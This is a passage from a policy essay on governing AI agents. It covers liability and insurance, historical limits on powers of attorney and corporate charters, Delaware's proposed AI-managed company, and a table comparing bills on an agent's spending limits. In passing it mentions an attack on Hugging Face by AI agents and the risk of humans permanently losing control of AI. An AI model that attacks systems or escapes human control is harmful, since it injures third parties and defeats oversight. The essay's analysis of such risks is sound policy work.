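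The main objection to liability is that it comes too late for irreversible harm. A court can't bring back people who have died, and if people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no courts left. Defenders can answer that the prospect of a lawsuit changes behavior in advance, but that works only as long as the company could pay the damages.

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and removes a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the precaution is well worth it. But a company with $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 million and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers could cover. Courts could also impose heavy penalties after near misses, when the company still exists and can pay. California's suit is partly an attempt to do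 this, since the attack on Hugging Face did little damage compared with what such agents might do elsewhere.

### Powers of attorney and company purposes

People have long used legal documents to limit those who act for them. A limited power of attorney might let someone sell one house for at least $300,000 before June 30, and a buyer's lawyer will usually ask to see it. A general power of attorney is far wider, but many US states still require the document to expressly permit certain dangerous acts, such as giving away the owner's property or passing the authority to someone else. A statute on AI agents could similarly require specific permission to borrow money, hire people or start other agents.

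Companies are a closer comparison, because they can outlive their founders and accumulate wealth. Early American legislatures limited both their lifespan and their capital. An 1811 New York law let manufacturers form companies with up to $100,000 in capital and a life of up to 20 years. Company charters also stated a purpose, and courts could treat any contract outside it as void. In 1875, Britain's House of Lords held that a company formed to make railway carriages could not be bound by a contract to finance a Belgian railway, even if every shareholder approved.

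That rule hurt people who had dealt with a company in good faith, and lawyers soon got around it by writing purpose clauses that listed every business they could think of. In 1918 the House of Lords reluctantly accepted one that let a rubber company underwrite an oil company's shares. Legislatures eventually abandoned the limit. Delaware now lets a corporation state its purpose as any lawful activity, and a British company's purposes are unrestricted unless its own articles restrict them.

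The same could happen to a law that required every AI agent to have a stated purpose. Owners would copy the broadest wording the regulator accepted, and suppliers would object if a court canceled orders they had already filled for an agent. A modern corporation may already have an open-ended goal, an unlimited life and no cap on its wealth. The law allows this partly because a corporation acts through people, who can refuse an order, report a crime or go to prison. Replacing those people with an AI agent removes that protection.

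Delaware is considering a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company, that would let an AI agent manage its daily affairs, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). The legal AI company Norm Ai is developing the plan with Delaware's secretary of state. The company would operate in a regulatory sandbox, which is a supervised trial of a new kind of business, not the closed computer environment that developers use for testing.

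The legal form would give other businesses a recognizable party to contract with. It would not by itself limit what the agent pursues, spends or does, so any such limits would have to come from the rules of the sandbox. The form could also limit victims' compensation. If the new company had ordinary limited liability and only $500 in assets, victims could recover at most $500 from it, however much harm the agent had done. Delaware could reduce this problem by requiring insurance and minimum capital.

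### Whether the prepaid card counts

Under the definitions in the EU's AI Act and the superintelligence bills, it makes no difference whether the shop's owner replaces the agent's bank login with a $500 card. Laws about limits and liability treat the card in different ways:

| Approach | Would it apply to the shop? | Would the card help the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, only to large AI companies | No |
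| Stop Rogue AI Act | Only as voluntary standards | Yes, if the standards recommend spending limits |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | If the agent acts for the owner on a large platform | Perhaps, as evidence of a limited scope |
| Approval of models | No, only to the developer | No |
| Approval of deployments | Yes | Yes |
| Liability for carelessness | Yes, if the agent does harm | Yes, as evidence of care |
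| Liability without fault for developers | No, the developer would pay | No, though it could reduce the harm |

The approaches that give the owner credit for the card are mostly the ones that reach small businesses. Requiring approval of every deployment would do this, but it would be impractically expensive because an inspector would have to visit the shop. Liability for carelessness is much cheaper because courts examine only the agents that have done harm, but someone has to say what a careful owner does.

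NIST's standards could help courts decide whether an agent's owner took reasonable care, since courts often look to industry standards for this, even voluntary ones. If NIST recommended a spending limit for any agent that can make payments, an owner who gave an agent an unrestricted bank login would find it harder to argue that they had been careful. NIST could also revise that advice without waiting for Congress. But it would still have to recommend an amount, and a limit of $500 a month might be more than a kitchenware shop needs but too low to be useful to an airline.
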